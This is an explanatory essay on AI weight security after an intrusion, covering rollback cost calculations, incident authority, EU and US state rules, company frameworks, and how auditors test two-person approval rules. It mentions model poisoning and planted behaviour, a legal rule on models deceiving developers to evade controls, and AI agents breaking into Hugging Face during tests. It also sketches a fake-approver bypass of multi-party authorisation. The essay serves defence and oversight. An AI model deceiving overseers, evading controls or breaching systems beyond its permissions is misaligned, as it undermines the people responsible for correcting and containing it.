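Suppose an intruder could write to a company's training cluster from 1 to 30 June. The company had finished version 1 of its model in May and made three more versions in June, each by training the previous one further. It recorded the hash of each version as soon as training ended and kept the hashes on a separate system that the intruder could not reach. In July it recalculates the hashes.

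| Version | Finished | Does the hash still match? | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 May | Yes | Nobody has changed the file since before the intrusion |
| 2 | 8 June | No | Somebody changed or replaced the file after 8 June |
| 3 | 18 June | Yes | Nobody has changed the file since 18 June, but the intruder had 17 days to influence its training |
| 4 | 28 June | Yes | Nobody has changed the file since 28 June, but the intruder had 27 days to influence its training |

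The company should withdraw version 2 immediately. It also needs to know whether version 3 was trained from the original version 2 or the altered one. It can check this in its training records if they include the hash of the file each run started from.

With a common type of hash, the chance that two different files match by accident is about 1 in 10<sup>77</sup>. But a hash describes the file only as it was when the company calculated the hash. If the intruder poisoned the training data on 10 June, the model was already poisoned when the company recorded its hash on 18 June, and the hashes will still match.

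Hashes of the data and code can show whether the June runs used exactly the files that the company had approved in May. If they did, the intruder did not alter those files, though the cluster may also have received unrecorded data. Examining the finished model may not settle whether the intruder tampered with it, because audits can miss planted behaviour.

Even version 1 is safe only if it predates the intrusion, and that date can be hard to establish. If the company keeps logs for 30 days and the first sign of the intruder is on the oldest day, the intruder may have arrived much earlier. This is one reason CISA recommends keeping logs for at least a year.

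The company now has to decide whether to keep version 4 or go back to version 1 and repeat a month of training. Let *C* be the cost of going back, *L* the loss if the company keeps a model that the intruder has altered, and *p* the chance that the intruder altered it. Going back is cheaper on average if

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose that going back costs $20 million and a compromised model would cause $1 billion of damage. The company should then go back if *p* is above 2%. If it first estimates *p* at 10%, and an audit that would detect half of all such changes finds nothing, the chance falls to

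(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 0.053, or 5.3%

This is still well above 2%, so the company should go back. An audit that detected 90% of changes would reduce the chance to about 1.1%, and keeping version 4 would be reasonable. Nobody has shown that audits of the largest models are that good. The figures are invented, and some kinds of harm are hard to express in money, but the calculation shows why returning to an old version can be the cautious choice even when it is expensive and tampering is unlikely.

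Going back is most justified when the intruder could change data, code or weights, the records cannot show what changed, and the model writes code or helps to train other models. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model whose compromise goes unnoticed for nine months, after which nobody can trust any of the software it helped to write. The company in the example would likewise have to trace everything that versions 2, 3 and 4 produced. Going back would probably be a waste of money if the intruder could only write to a folder that no training job ever read.

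Version 1 may also lack safety improvements that staff made in June, so they would have to review and reapply those changes. They should not repeat the June training with the same data, since that could poison the model again. They should also keep isolated copies of the three suspect versions, because a later test may reveal what the intruder did.

### Who can stop and restart a model

Stopping a training run for an hour wastes expensive computing time, but letting it continue could give an intruder time to copy or alter a model. The security engineer on duty should be able to stop any run without asking permission, and should not be punished for a reasonable false alarm. NIST recommends that organisations write incident roles into their policies and give people the authority to carry them out. A company that has not done this before an emergency may lose hours deciding who can stop a run.

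Withdrawing a model that customers use is a bigger decision, because hospitals or other businesses may depend on it. The head of security should be able to order a withdrawal without anyone else's approval, and the chief executive should not be able to reverse that order alone. The company should keep an older approved version ready as a replacement.

Restarting should be harder than stopping. CISA asks the team to tell senior leaders what it has done, what it has left undone and what risk remains, and lets reconnection depend on the leaders' confidence. That is a weak standard for a company in a hurry to release a model. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July 2026 after repairing one tool, and its agents then broke into Hugging Face. It would be better to require approval from both the head of security and someone with no responsibility for the release date. If the evidence is incomplete,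 or an executive is under suspicion, a committee of independent directors should decide.

Microsoft gave the teams investigating its stolen key three useful tests. They had to try to prove how the theft happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it did. An AI company could require similar evidence before it restarts training:

- The investigators can explain how the intruder got in, and outside testers have failed to get in by the same route.
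- The old credentials no longer work, and the rebuilt machines match trusted copies.
- The model and data come from before the intrusion, or the company can account for every later change.
- The monitoring system raises an alarm when testers repeat what the intruder did, and somebody responds in time.

Investigators sometimes never learn how the intruder got in, and a company cannot stay closed forever. Microsoft was still investigating nine months after it discovered the intrusion, and its customers needed their email throughout. An AI company in that position could restart with narrower permissions, but it should assume the unknown route is still open and keep its most valuable weights disconnected until it has replaced the systems the intruder might have come through.

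## What must AI developers do, and who checks?

A company that has closed a back door may also have to report it to a government. In December 2026, a developer that had signed the EU's Code of Practice had five days to tell the EU after it discovered a stolen copy of its weights. A developer probably did not have to tell California unless the theft had led to an injury.

These rules differ in content and in how binding they are. A court or regulator can punish a company for breaking a law, but a company can usually rewrite its voluntary commitments. Technical guidance describes good practice, and private companies can ignore it unless a law or contract requires it.

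### The EU's duties for the most capable models

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers.

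The Code of Practice explains what "adequate" might mean. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

That chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires each company to name the attackers it intends to stop. These attackers must include insiders, as well as outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access. Such a group is far weaker than the attacker in the draft SL5 standard. A company could therefore meet the Code's minimum for outsiders with defences that a leading intelligence agency would defeat, although it must also consider any other attackers it expects.

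The Code defines insider threats as "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources, and it names senior management as an example. Its measures include:

- a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device;
- a limit on how many people have direct access, and a review of permissions at least every six months;
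- background checks for people who can read or change the weights, or who manage access to them;
- isolated environments for models, and checks of training data for signs of tampering.

The list does not include multi-party authorisation or checking the weights in service against a signed hash. A company could adopt every listed measure and still let a single administrator copy or replace a model. Background checks also offer little protection against a chief executive who has already passed them.

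The Code exempts a model from its security measures if a more capable one is already free to download. This makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little, but less sense for tampering, which could still harm a hospital using the weaker model. Article 55 still applies to exempt models.

Companies that sign must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report, even if nobody was hurt. They must then update the report at least every four weeks and submit a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

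### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) requires a developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers both insiders and tampering. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same words.

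None of these laws sets a minimum level of security. They require each developer to describe its own practices and then follow them. A company that promises two people will approve every copy of the weights, and then lets an administrator skip the rule, has broken the law. A company that gives every administrator access, and never promised otherwise, may not have. This gives companies a reason to promise less, though customers and journalists could at least see that a framework was weak.

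The rules on incidents have a larger gap. All three laws cover unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A spy could copy a model, or an executive could make it secretly loyal to him, without triggering this rule. A separate rule covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this and only if the deception materially increases "catastrophic risk". That term refers to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

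| | EU Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Starts January 2027 | Starts January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline if someone steals weights and nobody is hurt | 5 days, for companies that signed the Code | None under the weights rule | None under the weights rule | None under the weights rule |
| Deadline if the theft leads to an injury | 5 days, for companies that signed the Code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
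| Required outside check of security | Independent reviews if the company's own expertise is inadequate | None | None | Independent audit every year |

New York will have a dedicated office, funded by developers, to enforce its law and write further rules, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. Those rules might eventually make the vague duty to describe security more specific. But Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says lawmakers cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California's limit is $1 million per violation. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours, so it may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

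The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the group predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That prediction seems right for a hidden access route, which outsiders are very unlikely to notice.

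Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient.

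The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough power. Since the law lets the company choose its own level of security, a company could get a favourable audit by committing to modest security and meeting that commitment.

The federal government may also challenge the state laws. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the Justice Department announced a task force in January 2026, following a December 2025 presidential order that opposed "onerous and excessive" state rules on AI. If a challenge succeeded, Illinois's audits might never begin.

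### What the companies have promised

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

Companies differ in how clearly their security policies identify the attackers they exclude, and Anthropic has been the most explicit. Its ASL-3 standard covered basic insider risk but excluded sophisticated insiders, as well as state programmes that target the company specifically. Anthropic replaced the policy containing that standard in February 2026, so the exclusion reflects the designed limits of the ASL-3 controls, but not necessarily Anthropic's position on newer models.

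The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists controls such as least privilege and independent security audits but does not name any class of attacker as out of scope. This sounds broader than Anthropic's policy but may only be vaguer, since a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI expects its controls to stop a bribed administrator. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules.

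The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends RAND's security level 2 (SL2) for most models that could help people cause serious harm, SL3 for a model that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. SL2 does not require protection against insiders, and SL4 would still leave a model exposed to the most capable states' top-priority operations.

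The EU Code requires protection against insider threats, so a company that leaves sophisticated insiders out of its security planning probably does not fully comply. But the Code specifies how skilled and well connected an attacker might be only for outsiders, so a company might argue that it is enough to protect against unsophisticated insiders, such as a curious engineer.

A voluntary promise can become binding if a company includes it in the framework it publishes under California's law. Even outside the framework, a large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

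### Guidance from NIST and others

NIST's guidance is more specific than the laws are about what engineers should build. Its *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommends least-privilege access to model weights and continuous monitoring of them. It also suggests hashes, digital signatures and multi-party authorisation where the risk justifies them. These measures would help against unauthorised copying and changes.

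NIST's general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, addresses insider risk with controls such as separation of duties and "dual authorization", its name for a two-person rule. Each organisation decides which actions need two people. NIST's 2025 incident guidance helps organisations plan whom to notify, but they have to look elsewhere for legal deadlines. In December 2025, NIST also published a preliminary draft that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI.

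A private developer does not have to follow any of this. But the three state laws require its published framework to describe how it incorporates national standards, so a developer that ignores NIST may have to explain itself publicly.

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies founded, recommends operations that require two or more administrators to cooperate. This guidance is voluntary, as is the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), which is meant to form the basis of a global standard that sets minimum security requirements.

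### How an auditor could test one claim

A company might claim that no one person can copy its model weights. A policy against doing so is weak evidence for that claim, because the software may still allow it. An auditor should use all three methods in NIST's handbook for assessing security controls: examining records and systems, interviewing people, and testing.

She would start by finding every copy of the model. The company's register might list the main storage and the servers that run the model but omit a backup or a version saved during training, so she should search the storage systems herself and compare the results with the register.

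Next she would read the access rules from the systems that enforce them, since a screenshot could be old or selective. She needs to know who can read the weights, and also who can change those permissions, replace the approval software, obtain the encryption keys or use emergency access.

Suppose copying a model's weights requires approval from two of six named people, and one of the six also manages the staff directory. That person could create an account for an imaginary colleague, add it to the approvers and use it to give the second approval for their own request. The software would record two approvals even though only one person had agreed to the copying. An employee who controls an AI agent with approval rights could do the same, so the auditor should count an agent and the person who directs it as one approver.

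She would then match every recorded copy of the weights with two approvals. A small sample might miss the problem. If one copy in 100 lacked proper approval, the chance that a random sample of 100 contained no bad ones would be

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37, or 37%

Software can check every entry in the access log. The auditor should also compare the log with separate records of how much data left the storage, because access through a back door might not appear in the log.

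Finally, she would ask for a live test. The company would put a dummy file under the same protection as the real weights, and she would confirm that the rules were identical. While she watched, a storage administrator acting alone would try to copy the file. Other people would then try to copy it through the staff directory, the key system, the backups and the servers' management controllers. Each attempt should fail and set off an alarm.

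| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | What the company intends | The systems may not follow it |
| Access rules | Who can copy the weights today | Someone may have changed them just before the audit |
| Logs | Who copied them in the past | A hidden route may leave no entry |
| Live test | Whether particular attempts fail | Nobody may have tried the route that works |

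Illinois's law entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", which should include rules and logs. It does not expressly mention live tests, so she should insist on them in her contract. The company may make her work on its premises and forbid her to copy anything. That is reasonable as long as she can run her own software there, because there may be thousands of log entries, too many to check by hand.

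### How much confidence an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest proposal for such audits. Independent experts would examine whole companies, including models that only staff use, with secure access to non-public information. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain work from the proposal.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which indicate how far someone can trust an audit's conclusions. At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company provides. They recommend AAL-1, the best current practice, as a starting point for advanced AI generally. They say the leading developers should soon reach AAL-2, which involves more access, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation.

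An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, and neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. An auditor today could find the flaw in the staff directory, but could not guarantee that the company wasn't hiding a chief executive's back door.

Audits also go out of date quickly. Adding one administrator the day after the auditor leaves could make the claim about copying false, and under Illinois's timetable the next audit might be a year away. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and that the conclusion lapse when those conditions change. For the weights, software could continuously monitor the list of approvers and alert the auditor whenever someone changes it.

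### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Companies have good reason not to publish everything an auditor finds. A spy could learn whom to bribe from a report that names the six approvers, and an attacker could exploit an unrepaired flaw that a report describes. All three state laws therefore let developers remove details from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

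The objection is much weaker for general facts. A two-person rule still works if a thief knows about it. Publishing the types of attacker a company prepares for reveals somewhat more, since a government could learn that the company has no real defence against its attacks. But leading intelligence agencies can probably work this out anyway, while customers and legislators may not be able to.

Secrecy also protects companies from embarrassment. A company could cite security to remove the statement "one administrator can copy every model" and never fix the problem. The state laws require companies to describe and justify what they remove, as far as security allows, and to keep the full text for five years, but someone independent still has to read that text.

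Illinois's disclosure rules are weak. The company publishes a redacted audit report within 30 days, and the copy the attorney general can request may also be redacted. EU signatories must give the Commission's AI Office unredacted security descriptions, except where national security law requires redactions. Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the board and executives, and in some cases to regulators.

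A regulator that stored detailed confidential reports from every AI company would hold a list of their weaknesses, and the Salt Typhoon case shows that spies target sensitive government records. Officials could reduce this risk by reading the most sensitive pages at the company and keeping only their conclusions.

Some information is most useful to other companies. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked sharing information about threats and incidents second in importance, and audit protocols seventh. A company that finds a back door in a supplier's product should privately warn the supplier and other customers before telling the public, because early publication could help intruders use the back door elsewhere.

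A sensible arrangement would be to publish the audit's scope, date, assurance level and main conclusions, along with the attackers considered. The auditor and regulator would see the technical details. If the auditor finds that one person can copy the weights, the company could have a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, to fix the fault before the finding becomes public. Without a deadline, the company could leave the fault unfixed and keep claiming that it was too dangerous to disclose.
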